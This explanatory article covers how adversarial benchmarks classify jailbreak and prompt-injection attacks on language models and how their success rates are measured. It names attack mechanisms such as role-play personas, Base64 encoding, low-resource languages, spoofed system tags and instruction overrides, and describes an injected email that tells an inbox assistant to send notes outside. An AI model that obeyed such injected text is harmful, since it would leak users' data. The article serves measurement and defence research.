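# Tactics, techniques and prompt variants in adversarial benchmarks for language models

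## What are tactics, techniques and variants, and what are they used to measure?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one short piece (a token) at a time. Companies that build chatbots on these models train them further to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a crime. An adversarial prompt is an input meant to make the model depart from its instructions or from this safety training. Researchers collect adversarial prompts into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs that anyone can run on any model. They usually sort the prompts into broad tactics, such as role-play or encoding, and into specific techniques within each tactic. Many benchmarks include several versions, or variants, of each technique, because a model can respond differently to each one.

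*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt-injection attacks, distinguishes between "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", terms that people often use interchangeably. A jailbreak targets the model's safety training to get content that the model learned to refuse. A prompt injection overrides the instructions of an application or its user, and it works because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from the other text it reads. The attacker can type the injection into the chat (direct injection) or plant it in a web page, email or document that the model will read later (indirect injection). Many attacks are both jailbreaks and injections, but getting a translation tool to write harmless code is only an injection, because it breaks the application's rule without eliciting content the model learned to refuse. If someone coaxes forbidden content out of a model with no application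 around it, there is no instruction to override, so the attack is only a jailbreak.

A judge, which can be a person, a program or a second language model, then reads each reply and decides whether the attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes. Some researchers instead report the share of base requests that succeed. A base request is what the prompt asks for before anyone applies a technique to it.

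Damianakis and Psounis treat the judge as a fixed yes/no classifier and success as a probability. For a prompt $x$, on a given model with given settings, let $R$ be the reply and let $J(R) = 1$ when the judge counts the reply as a success. Then the prompt has a success probability

$$p(x) = \Pr[\,J(R) = 1\,].$$

$p(x)$ is a probability because a model normally draws each token at random from a distribution, so $R$ can change between runs with the same $x$. A single run yields a one or a zero, which is weak evidence of $p(x)$. A different prompt has a different $p(x)$, even if it asks for the same thing in nearly the same words.

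### Four levels in one benchmark

Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky (2024), in *Are You Human?*, compiled 210 prompts that a person could use to expose a chatbot posing as a human, for example in a romance scam or a fake call from the tax office. The prompts fall into two groups. An "implicit challenge" is meant to make the model drop the role its operator assigned. An "explicit challenge" is a small task with a definite answer, easy for most people but hard for the models of the time, such as counting the letters in a word or saying which of two decimals is larger.

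Most of the techniques in the implicit challenges come from jailbreak research. But these challenges mainly attack the operator's persona, so by the definitions above many of them act as direct injections. The explicit challenges are adversarial only in a loose sense, because they are ordinary questions and the model reveals what it is by failing them.

Gressel and colleagues call an overarching strategy a tactic and a specific implementation of it a technique. They wrote five variants of each technique, a variant being one concrete prompt that carries the technique out. The 42 techniques therefore give 210 prompts:

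| Tactic | General approach | Techniques | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Implicit challenges* | | 33 | 165 |
| Role-play | Gives the model a character supposedly free of its rules | 8 | 40 |
| Competing objectives | Sets following instructions against another of the model's goals | 7 | 35 |
| Mismatched generalisation | Uses a format, such as an encoding, that safety training rarely covers | 3 | 15 |
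| Competing objectives with mismatched generalisation | Joins techniques from both | 3 | 15 |
| Low-resource language | Uses Zulu, Scottish Gaelic or Hmong | 3 | 15 |
| Combined low-resource languages | Pairs two of those languages | 3 | 15 |
| Output formatting | Asks for the reply as, for example, a poem or a story | 5 | 25 |
| Few-shot | Puts three examples before the request | 1 | 5 |
| *Explicit challenges* | | 9 | 45 |
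| String processing | Asks for counts and comparisons of letters and words | 6 | 30 |
| Basic mathematics | Asks about decimals, digits and signs | 3 | 15 |

In one branch of this tree, mismatched generalisation is the tactic, Base64 (a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits) is a technique within it, and a particular prompt containing a particular sentence in Base64 is a variant. A fourth level, the repeat, does not appear in the table. It is a further run of exactly the same prompt on the same model with the same settings. Benchmark designers write the variants, whereas repeats occur only when someone runs the test.

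How the variants differ depends on the technique. For some of the role-play techniques, Gressel and colleagues kept the prompt and changed only the sentence they wanted the model to produce. For others, such as prompts that try to extract the conversation so far, they kept the core idea and changed the prompt's structure. The number of prompts per tactic also varies widely, with forty for role-play and five for few-shot prompting. Another team could reasonably have grouped the prompts differently, and Damianakis and Psounis count more than a dozen earlier taxonomies based on incompatible principles.

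### The 2024 test

Each test was a scripted conversation. It began with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) containing a persona, followed by a fixed opening message from that persona. The tester replied with one of the 210 challenges, and the model's next message was scored.

Gressel and colleagues used two personas, a friendly car salesman and a rude tax agent trying to extract personal details from the person he had called. Each persona had a "naive" version, which contained little beyond the role, and a "robust" version, which added examples of explicit challenges and guidance on handling implicit ones. They tested both versions on nine leading models from a public chatbot ranking as of 22 August 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. If each of the 210 prompts ran once for every combination of model, persona and version, there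 were 7,560 conversations.

Short scripts checked replies to the explicit challenges, which have right answers. GPT-4o, one of the nine models under test, judged replies to the implicit ones. The researchers labelled every reply "AI" or "human" by hand and compared the judge's verdicts with their own. The judge's balanced accuracy, which is the mean of theyes-or-no accuracy on replies labelled "AI" and on replies labelled "human", averaged 92.8%. When most attacks fail, a judge that always answered "human" would score well on plain accuracy but get only 50% on balanced accuracy.

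Even a good judge can make a low success rate look several points higher than it is. If a judge mistook 7.2% of failed attacks for successes and 7.2% of successful attacks for failures, a true success rate of about 18% would be measured as 22.9%, because there are many more failed attacks to misjudge.

Implicit challenges exposed the model in 22.9% of attempts and explicit challenges in 78.4%, averaged over models, personas and strengths. With all results pooled, the salesman persona was exposed in 43.2% of cases in the naive version and 21.3% in the robust one, and the tax agent in 42.5% and 28.8%. Rates varied widely between models. As the naive salesman, Gemini 1.5 Pro was exposed in 85.8% of cases and GPT-4o in 22.9%.

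These pooled averages seem to weight each tactic equally, however many prompts it has. The mean of the four averages is 34.0%, the same as when the two headline rates are weighted by number of tactics (eight and two). Weighting those rates by number of prompts (165 and 45) gives 34.8%. The difference is small here, but equal weighting would mean that the five few-shot prompts count as much as the forty role-play prompts.

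Some implicit attacks were very effective, even though the implicit average was low. Prompts that combined competing objectives with mismatched generalisation were the most effective implicit tactic in every setting. They exposed Mistral's model 93% of the time, compared with 69% for the explicit challenges.

The 78.4% failure rate partly reflects the models' obedience to their assigned role, as well as how badly the models of 2024 could count. The salesman's system prompt told the model to act confused when a customer raised anything other than Audi cars, and to steer the conversation back. A model that obeyed would ignore the counting question and so fail the challenge. Gressel and colleagues found that models often dismissed the task and carried on with the role. When the researchers replaced the persona with a plain instruction to solve mathematics and string tasks, the models did better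 than they had with the robust personas, even though the robust prompts contained worked examples. The researchers also suspected that the demand for very short answers contributed to the failures, because it left the models no room to work through the problem.

The researchers also tested the explicit challenges on 93 paid online participants. They rejected 37 submissions, partly because some people had finished too fast or had evidently used AI. The remaining participants answered 78% of the challenges correctly, against an average of 56% for the best model. A rule that treats any wrong answer as proof of a machine would therefore misclassify roughly one human answer in five. In the study of implicit challenges, 20 of the 41 participants asked to play the salesman or the scammer turned out to be using language models to write their replies. Some were answering fluently in Hmong or in Base64.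 After the researchers removed those 20, the judge correctly classified 89% of the human replies as human.

### Counting and arithmetic in 2026

The explicit results no longer show what current models can do. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) put five letter-counting questions to six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each question 100 times with reasoning (step-by-step working before the answer) switched off and 100 times with it set to high. The models were right in 80.3% of runs without reasoning and 99.3% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no mistakes in either condition.

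The same experiment supports the suspicion about short answers. Even with reasoning off, the two Claude models usually spelled the word out letter by letter in the visible reply. The two OpenAI models almost never did, and they gained most when Halimeh and colleagues turned reasoning on.

Smaller models whose weights anyone can download have also caught up on the simple tasks. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on counting characters, finding a letter, recognising palindromes and picking the longest string. For models with 27 billion parameters or more, 25 of 32 results were at least 90%. No model scored above 6.75% on the hardest task, which was to copy out the passage between two character positions in a long document.

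The remaining difficulty is mostly length. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) had 205 models count rows of identical items. The median model counted reliably up to 50 and then failed abruptly, while the best reached 627. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found that models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, lost accuracy as the numbers grew towards 100 digits. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code removed most of its errors.

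None of these researchers tested a model playing a salesman or a tax agent, so their results do not update the 78.4% figure. They do show that a short counting question no longer distinguishes people from a capable model that is willing to respond and has enough space to work out the answer.

Small changes to a question could still determine whether a chatbot answered it correctly. In April 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT account announced that the chatbot could at last count the letter r in "strawberry", which chatbots had failed to do for years. TechRadar (2026) reported that it failed when users asked about "cranberry" instead.

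### Why five variants?

Gressel and colleagues say they wrote five variants of each technique to account for the "inherent randomness" of text generation. They do not report, in the main text or the appendix, how many times they ran each prompt or what temperature they used. Temperature is the setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its choices over possible next tokens. Without these details, readers cannot tell how much randomness there was.

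Suppose that each prompt ran once and that three of a technique's five variants exposed the model. That score could arise because every variant works 60% of the time, or because three always work and two never do. Someone who wanted to use the technique or defend against it would draw quite different lessons from these two cases.

Halimeh and colleagues repeated every question in the letter-counting experiment 100 times, which shows that variation between questions is distinct from variation between runs. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 was right in 76.8% of its runs overall, but its scores on the individual questions were 95, 0, 100, 99 and 90 out of 100. The zero came from a made-up word, and chance does not explain it. GPT-5.4-mini was right 44 times out of 100 on another made-up word, so the same wording did produce different outcomes from run to run.

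When five variants are run once each, both the changes in wording and randomness affect the score. Separating the two effects requires running the same prompt more than once.

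## How are tactics and techniques drawn up, and why do the lists differ?

The words "tactic" and "technique" came to prompt research from computer security, and "tactic" changed its meaning. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders do inside computer networks. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces the catalogue to exercises on MITRE's own network, in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. The teams needed shared names for each behaviour. MITRE published the catalogue in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

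MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic in ATT&CK as the "why" of an action, meaning its goal, and a technique as the "how". The goal of getting login credentials is a tactic, copying them out of the operating system is a technique, and copying them from one particular store in Windows is a sub-technique. A procedure is what a particular intruder did and the tools they used. One procedure can contain several techniques. MITRE gives an example with three, in which an intruder runs a scripting tool, injects code into another program and reads credentials from its memory.

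Gressel and colleagues, like many prompt researchers, use "tactic" for a group of related methods. So does HiddenLayer, an AI security company that publishes a taxonomy of adversarial prompt engineering (APE). *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* (Parker, Simpson and Lu, 2025) adopts the hierarchy of tactics, techniques and procedures, which comes from military doctrine, but replaces procedures with prompts. A technique is a pattern that recurs across prompts, such as forbidding the model to use words of refusal. In the current wording of HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy*, tactics group techniques by the mechanism they exploit. For example, the tactic "context manipulation" includes faking a tool's output and faking an earlier conversation. The attacker's goal belongs to a separate layer, called the objective.

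Lu (2026), in *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy*, explains the change by noting that anyone who reads a prompt can see how it works but usually has to guess what the attacker wanted. A person who tells a model to ignore its previous instructions may want the system prompt, another customer's data or an unauthorised action. If "tactic" meant the goal, the same prompt would be classified under different tactics depending on the guess. Goals are also easily confused with the means of reaching them. HiddenLayer's first list of objectives included evading input and output filters, which an attacker does to reach some other goal. Lu rebuilt that list in June 2026 under the three standard headings of computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

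MITRE also has a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, which is organised into tactics and techniques like ATT&CK. It lists prompt injection and jailbreaks, but Parker and colleagues found these entries too coarse to guide defences against particular prompts. They suggested adding their own taxonomy below these entries, so a HiddenLayer tactic would be two levels below a MITRE tactic.

Two classifications from 2026 avoid the word. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, divide jailbreaks into families, categories and "leaves", the smallest branches of the tree. They wrote for MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The taxonomy of Damianakis and Psounis, called PIAtlas, has classes, techniques and sub-techniques. The terms line up roughly as follows:

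| Scheme | Attacker's goal | Broad family of means | Specific means | Concrete instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Tactic | Technique | Sub-technique | Procedure |
| HiddenLayer | Objective | Tactic | Technique | Prompt |
| *Are You Human?* | Not classified | Tactic | Technique | Variant |
| MLCommons 0.7 | Not classified | Family | Leaf | Prompt |
| PIAtlas | Not classified | Class | Technique | Template |

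### One attack on five axes

Vocabulary explains only part of the disagreement, because researchers also sort attacks by different properties. Suppose that an AI assistant has the job of summarising a user's inbox. One of the emails contains an instruction, written in Base64, to send the user's meeting notes to an outside address. There are at least five ways to classify this attack:

- Mechanism, or how the text works on the model: obfuscation, because the encoding hides the instruction from filters that check only plain text.
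- Goal, or what the attacker wants: the theft of data.
- Hazard, or the kind of harm that could result: a breach of privacy.
- Delivery channel, or how the text reaches the model: indirectly, through an email.
- Search method, or how the attacker found the wording: by hand, or with a program that tried many versions.

Each of these can change while the others stay the same. If the attacker puts the same encoded text on a web page, only the delivery channel changes. The goal and the hazard are nearly the same in this example, but they can differ. Someone who gets a company's chatbot to produce a slur may want to damage the company's reputation, while the hazard is hateful content.

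Damianakis and Psounis extracted 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and label sets. Of these, 779 describe how someone builds the text of an attack, which is what PIAtlas classifies. The other 709 concern other properties, such as goals, delivery and search methods. Many schemes mix several properties in one list. If a list contains "indirect injection", "data theft" and "encoding", the email above belongs under all three, and the success rates for those categories will partly count the same attacks.

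Even lists that cover only jailbreaks can group attacks by different properties. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming challenge, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It lists 50 strategies in seven families, including impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload and obfuscation. The families group strategies by means, although the name "privilege escalation" comes from the tradition of grouping by goal. MITRE's ATT&CK describes that goal as "The adversary is trying to gain higher-level permissions".

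Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted 17 published attacks mainly by how the attacker produces the prompt. A role-play prompt that a person wrote and one that a program evolved can therefore belong to different classes, whereas a list of mechanisms would keep them together. A company needs a list of mechanisms to train its model against the kinds of text that get through, but it needs to know how the prompts were produced to estimate how much skill or computing power an attack requires.

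### Hazard and attack

Chu and colleagues kept a separate list of what the prompts asked for. They tested nine models with 160 forbidden questions from 16 categories of violation. Maple and colleagues also insist on separating hazards from attacks. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as violent crime or a loss of privacy, and an attack as a strategy for getting the model to produce it. An attacker can use one attack for many hazards or several attacks for the same hazard. MLCommons already had a list of hazards in AILuminate, its general safety benchmark, but you cannot tell from that list which kinds of manipulation a model resists.

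The distinction matters when comparing techniques. Suppose a model complies with 1% of requests about weapons and 20% of requests for dubious medical advice, whatever technique the attacker uses. If a benchmark happened to pair encoding with weapons and role-play with medicine, role-play would appear twenty times as effective as encoding because of the difference in topics.

The remedy is to apply every technique to the same base requests. It also helps to test those requests without any technique first. For version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons used 1,200 ordinary prompts from twelve hazard categories as the baseline. The testers then ran altered versions of the prompts and measured how far the model's safety grade fell. Each request keeps its hazard label when altered, so the testers can break down the results by hazard, technique or both.

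### How MLCommons drew up its list

Version 0.5 grouped its attacks under descriptive labels that nobody had derived systematically. Maple and colleagues saw several problems with this. Famous jailbreaks, especially role-play templates, tend to crowd out less familiar methods. Two organisations that build test sets from the same loose labels may end up with quite different prompts. When a model's score improves, it can be hard to tell whether the model became safer or the mix of attacks changed.

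Maple and colleagues responded with version 0.7, published in February 2026. MLCommons (2026) describes it as groundwork for a benchmark and leaves scores to version 1.0. The team withheld scores because they had only overall figures for judge accuracy, which can hide the fact that a judge is accurate on one kind of attack and inaccurate on another. For example, a judge that misclassifies encoded replies would distort the score for encoding but not the score for role-play.

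The procedure begins by limiting the taxonomy to attacks that fit in a single message from an ordinary user with no access to the model's internals. The taxonomy leaves out attacks spread over several turns, instructions planted in documents, tampering with training data, faults in the surrounding software and attacks that rely on other languages. In *Are You Human?*, the last exclusion alone would remove 30 of the 165 implicit challenges.

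The next step is to define every branch of the tree by a single principle: how the attacker manipulates one prompt to make the model break its safety or security rules. The attacker's intent and the resulting harm do not affect the classification. Maple and colleagues chose one tree over several independent scales because a tree makes it easier to give each prompt a single place.

They then searched for evidence of the items they would classify, which were kinds of attack reused across prompts. They searched academic databases for the years 2015 to 2025 following PRISMA, a protocol for systematic reviews that originated in medicine. It requires researchers to fix their search terms and reasons for exclusion in advance. They also searched curated lists on the code-sharing site GitHub, because some important jailbreaks circulated among practitioners before any paper described them. A separate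 rule admits an attack that suddenly becomes prominent, for instance through press coverage or rapid uptake by practitioners.

Maple and colleagues set the stopping rules before they drew the tree. The work ends when a full pass through the collected attacks requires no new branch, split or merger. At that point, no two branches may describe the same mechanism, every leaf must have at least one real example, and every collected attack must fit exactly one leaf. The tree must also be small enough to use and its distinctions meaningful to practitioners, which are both matters of judgement.

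The first draft came from the top down, out of existing taxonomies and experience. It had four families, each with its own rule for dividing further:

| Family | How the prompt works | First division |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Respells or rewords the request but keeps its meaning | Edits to one prompt; changes meant for reuse across many prompts |
| Encoding abuse | Hides the request in an encoding or a rigid format | Unicode tricks; wrappers such as data structures |
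| Overt carriers | Openly tries to displace the model's rules | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | Relies on how the parts of the prompt fit together | Misleading context; assembly from fragments |

The team then tested the tree from the bottom up, placing every collected attack on it according to its dominant mechanism. They flagged attacks that fitted two leaves or none, and any branch that was becoming a catch-all. To fix these problems, they first tightened the definitions, and split or merged branches only if that failed. After each change, they placed the whole collection again. They alternated between rethinking the tree and testing it until the stopping rules were met.

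If an attack still does not fit, the team describes what is new about it, looks for others that use the same trick, adds a trial branch and reclassifies the collection. The team keeps the branch only if it explains something the old tree could not. Finally, the team gives each leaf a definition, an example and cues for what to include and exclude, so that people in other organisations can label new prompts the same way.

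This method is more careful than collecting well-known jailbreaks and grouping them under names, and it lets an outsider check why an attack is included or left out. But the result does not always follow the principle, stated by Maple and colleagues, that a prompt's place should depend only on what an observer can see in it. The perturbation family separates edits that a person makes by hand for one prompt from rewrites produced by automated pipelines or long probing campaigns. Both branches contain a leaf for paraphrases, so a labeller who sees only a paraphrased request may not be able to tell how it was produced, and therefore which leaf is right. Damianakis and Psounis likewise classify the MLCommons taxonomy as one that mixes search method and delivery into its main axis.

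### One label or several?

Many real prompts combine several mechanisms, such as giving the model a persona, encoding the request and forbidding a refusal. Under the MLCommons rule, the labeller must decide which mechanism dominates. If none clearly does, the prompt stays out of the taxonomy until a future version. Excluding these prompts, which are the hardest to classify, makes it easier to satisfy the rule that every collected attack must fit exactly one leaf.

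HiddenLayer accepts overlap between techniques. Parker and colleagues expected prompts to combine techniques and allowed a technique to apply to only part of a prompt. Their original list included "attack concatenation" as a technique, but Lu removed it in 2026, so combining techniques no longer counts as a technique itself.

Damianakis and Psounis built PIAtlas around combination. They begin with a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction in its input, which they divide into six decisions. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and an attacker can alter each part without changing the request. This gives six classes:

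- Instruction manipulation changes the instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones.
- Structural spoofing makes text look as if it came from a trusted source, such as the system.
- Obfuscation disguises the wording.
- Social engineering supplies a reason to comply, such as urgency or authority.
- Scenario framing changes the situation, for example with a persona or a fictional world.
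- Output coercion restricts the form of the answer.

The classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Labels apply to stretches of text, so a prompt receives every class that appears in it. For example, a persona announced through a fake system tag counts as both scenario framing and structural spoofing. Written rules settle the recurring borderline cases. A claim of authority is social engineering in ordinary prose but structural spoofing in a fake system tag. Arguing that the model should not refuse is social engineering, while simply forbidding a refusal is output coercion.

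Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets to see what attacks contain. Nearly half of the 868,374 records were exact duplicates, which left 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They labelled 8,663 templates, which are attack texts with the specific request removed. Of these, 4,663 came from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences.

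The median benchmark template contained two classes and three techniques, and 38.3% contained only one class. Attacks usually combine techniques, but the figures depend on what counts as a technique. PIAtlas treats a plain command as instruction manipulation, and that class appears in 99% of the benchmark templates, so a template with two classes usually combines a command with one other kind of technique. The share with at least three classes is a stricter measure of combination, at 23.5% for the benchmarks and 77.1% for the competition.

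Agent Security Bench (ASB) also has a large effect on the benchmark figures because it supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates. These combine five wrappers with 400 tool names, so they represent only five ways of building an attack. About 1,200 of them contain only instruction manipulation. Without ASB, the share of single-class templates falls from 38% to about 22%, and the share with three or more classes rises from 23.5% to about 41%.

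### Do labellers agree?

A technique's score means little if two people would assign different prompts to that technique. PIAtlas used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to label its templates. The model received one template at a time, listed every technique it found and quoted the words that showed each one. More than 99.5% of the quotations matched the template word for word. Two runs on the same 64 templates gave nearly identical labels.

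Damianakis, the first author, then labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's labels or the source of each text. Each template required a yes-or-no decision for each of six classes, and Damianakis and the model agreed on 97.7% of the 1,800 decisions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.95.

The agreement looks weaker when the whole set of labels has to match. The two sets of classes were identical for 87.3% of the templates, about what one would expect from six independent decisions that each match 97.7% of the time. At the finer level of techniques, only 56% of the templates received identical sets. Many of the mismatches must have been partial, since a score that gives credit for overlap was 0.92 out of 1. Still, results for single techniques depend on these finer labels, and Damianakis and Psounis advise anyone who reports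 such results to allow for the noise.

These figures compare a model's labels with those of only one person, who had helped write the rules. They show that a model can apply the rules much as one of their creators does, but two people who had no part in writing them might agree less with each other.

A single-label system also has this problem. The labeller doesn't have to list every mechanism in a prompt, but must judge which one matters most. Two labellers could agree that a prompt contains a persona and an encoding and still put it in different categories.

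### Do the labels correspond to anything in the text?

Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether a program would group the attacks in a similar way without their labels. They used a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They instructed it to represent the rhetorical strategy of each benchmark template and ignore its topic. A standard algorithm then sorted the templates into 33 clusters, the number of techniques that occur among them.

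The clusters agreed with the PIAtlas labels at 0.51, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Without the instruction about strategy, the same encoder scored 0.36. Grouping the templates by their source benchmark scored 0.40. Leaving out ASB narrowed the gap between the instructed encoder and the grouping by benchmark from 0.11 to 0.05, with scores of 0.37 and 0.32. The labels therefore reflect something in the text beyond its origin, though the margin is modest.

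A second result is less favourable. On a simpler map with ten clusters, two templates from the same benchmark shared a cluster in 98% of cases if they used the same techniques and in 39% if they did not. Templates from different benchmarks that used the same techniques shared a cluster in only 0.3% of cases, compared with 15% for random pairs. Each benchmark's style evidently influenced the encoder more than the technique did.

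Texts under the same label can look quite different and still work in the same way, so their differences don't make the label wrong. But the texts called "structural spoofing" in one benchmark may have little in common with those in another. A model that resists the first set may not resist the second, so success rates reported under the same name are not automatically comparable.

### What the counting rule does to a score

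How a benchmark counts prompts that combine techniques can change a technique's score even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, of which 40 use only role-play, 40 use only an encoding and 20 use both. Each technique alone succeeds in 10% of its prompts and the combination succeeds in 50%, so 18 prompts succeed in total.

| Treatment of the twenty combined prompts | Role-play | Encoding | Combination |
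|---|---|---|---|
| File them under role-play | 14 of 60 (23%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | – |
| File them under encoding | 4 of 40 (10%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | – |
| Give them both labels | 14 of 60 (23%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | – |
| Make them a separate category | 4 of 40 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Leave them out | 4 of 40 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | – |

With one label per prompt, every attack counts once and the categories add up to the total. But either technique can look more than twice as effective as the other, depending on which label the combined prompts get. If combined prompts get both labels, both techniques look fairly strong, because the same ten successes count towards each. Those two rates don't show that neither technique does much alone. Leaving out the combined prompts gives accurate rates for each technique alone but omits the most effective attack.

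A separate category shows the effect of combining tactics most clearly, and Gressel and colleagues did this for two kinds of combination. Their results revealed how strong competing objectives and mismatched generalisation are together. If they had divided the 15 prompts that combine them between the two parent tactics, both averages would have risen slightly and the effect would have been hidden.

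But the number of combinations grows quickly. The 4,663 benchmark templates in PIAtlas have 631 different sets of labels, or about seven templates per set. Few of those sets would contain enough prompts for a reliable success rate. A benchmark can therefore have separate categories for only a few combinations, which its designers choose in advance.

The best compromise is to record every technique in each prompt and publish those labels with the individual results. Anyone who wants category counts that sum to the number of prompts can then use a fixed order of priority to keep one label per prompt. If a file records only the dominant technique, the others cannot be recovered from it. Maple and colleagues are right that a published benchmark needs a counting rule that everyone applies in the same way, but researchers can apply it when they report results.

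Changes to the list cause a similar problem over time. In the June 2026 revision, Lu added three techniques, removed four and turned three others into subtypes. One of these now belongs to "translated language", so a score under that name may cover more prompts than it did a year earlier. Maple and colleagues try to prevent this by adding new leaves without moving old prompts. This keeps scores comparable between versions, but it also preserves early mistakes.

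### What the lists leave untested

A classification also shows what a benchmark lacks. Damianakis and Psounis, who define six classes, found that four benchmarks for AI agents, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, use only two to four of those classes. None of the four benchmarks contains any scenario framing, so a good result on them is no evidence that an agent resists attacks that use personas or fictional settings.

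Obfuscation appeared in 69% of the competition templates and 5% of the benchmark templates, and social engineering in 67% and 29%. Scenario framing was rarer in the competition, at 4% against 14%. This suggests that people who face a live defence use methods that fixed benchmarks underrepresent. But the evidence comes from one competition about email, and the labelled sample overrepresents entries that got the assistant to send a message.

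Coverage figures also depend on the list. In *Talk Is (Not) Cheap*, a paper from the security company Palo Alto Networks, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) built a grid of four targets by six techniques from 932 studies of attacks on language models. AgentDojo, InjecAgent and a third benchmark, HarmBench, occupy separate parts of this grid and cover at most 25% of it. Whole kinds of threat, such as attacks that disrupt a service, have no standard test. InjecAgent covers two of the six PIAtlas classes. Both audits find large gaps, but each figure is a share of the categories chosen for that list, not of all possible attacks.

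One test for a technique may not be enough to cover it. Strom and colleagues warn that a technique may have many procedures and that nobody can know them all in advance. In their example, a defender who watches for one Windows program that displays network settings misses an intruder who gets the same information through another program. A benchmark with one role-play prompt has the same weakness, which is why Damianakis and Psounis recommend several distinct templates for every class.

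## Why does the same prompt get different answers?

A prompt that a language model refuses on one run may succeed on the next, because models normally generate text with some randomness. For each new token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one in a random draw weighted by those scores. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process, with new scores for the longer text, until the answer is complete.

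### Scores, temperature and seeds

A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature stretches the gaps between the scores, so the top token takes nearly all the probability. A high temperature shrinks the gaps and evens out the probabilities.

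Suppose only two tokens can start a reply. One begins a refusal and has a score of 2, and the other begins a compliant reply and has a score of 0. At $T = 1$ the second token has a probability of $1/(e^2 + 1)$, or 0.12. At $T = 0.5$ the gap between the scores doubles to 4 and the probability falls to 0.018. At $T = 2$ the probability is 0.27.

Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, but not necessarily safer. If the two scores were swapped, so that complying scored higher than refusing, lowering the temperature from $T = 1$ to $T = 0.5$ would raise the chance of complying from 0.88 to 0.98. A tester who lowers the temperature can therefore expect some prompts to succeed less often and others more often.

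The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the model produces the same answer. A new seed changes the draws but not the probabilities, so the prompt's success probability $p(x)$ stays the same, and runs that differ only in their seed are repeats.

One early draw can determine the rest of the answer, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next scores. A reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. In the two-token example at $T = 1$, suppose that the judge counts 90% of replies with a complying start as successes, and 1% of those with a refusing start. The prompt then succeeds about 12% of the time, and more than nine-tenths of those successes begin with the complying token. A reasoning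 model makes many more draws before its answer begins, and any of them can change that answer.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

The softmax formula would divide by zero at $T = 0$, so programs always pick the highest-scoring token instead, a method called greedy decoding. Nothing is chosen at random, so the seed has no effect, and in theory the same prompt should always get the same answer.

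In 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All of the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

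These differences begin with rounding. A computer stores fractional numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a program adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model's scores come from huge numbers of such sums. The errors are usually tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal scores.

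*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the two most likely next words switched order between runs of the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word and the answers diverged from there.

Researchers disagree about why the order of the additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the varying order in which a graphics processor (GPU) runs its many parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. When a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, the result was identical every time. On a real service, however, the server processes requests from different users together in batches. The size of the batch affects how the program splits up its sums,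 and it varies with how busy the server is, which a user cannot see.

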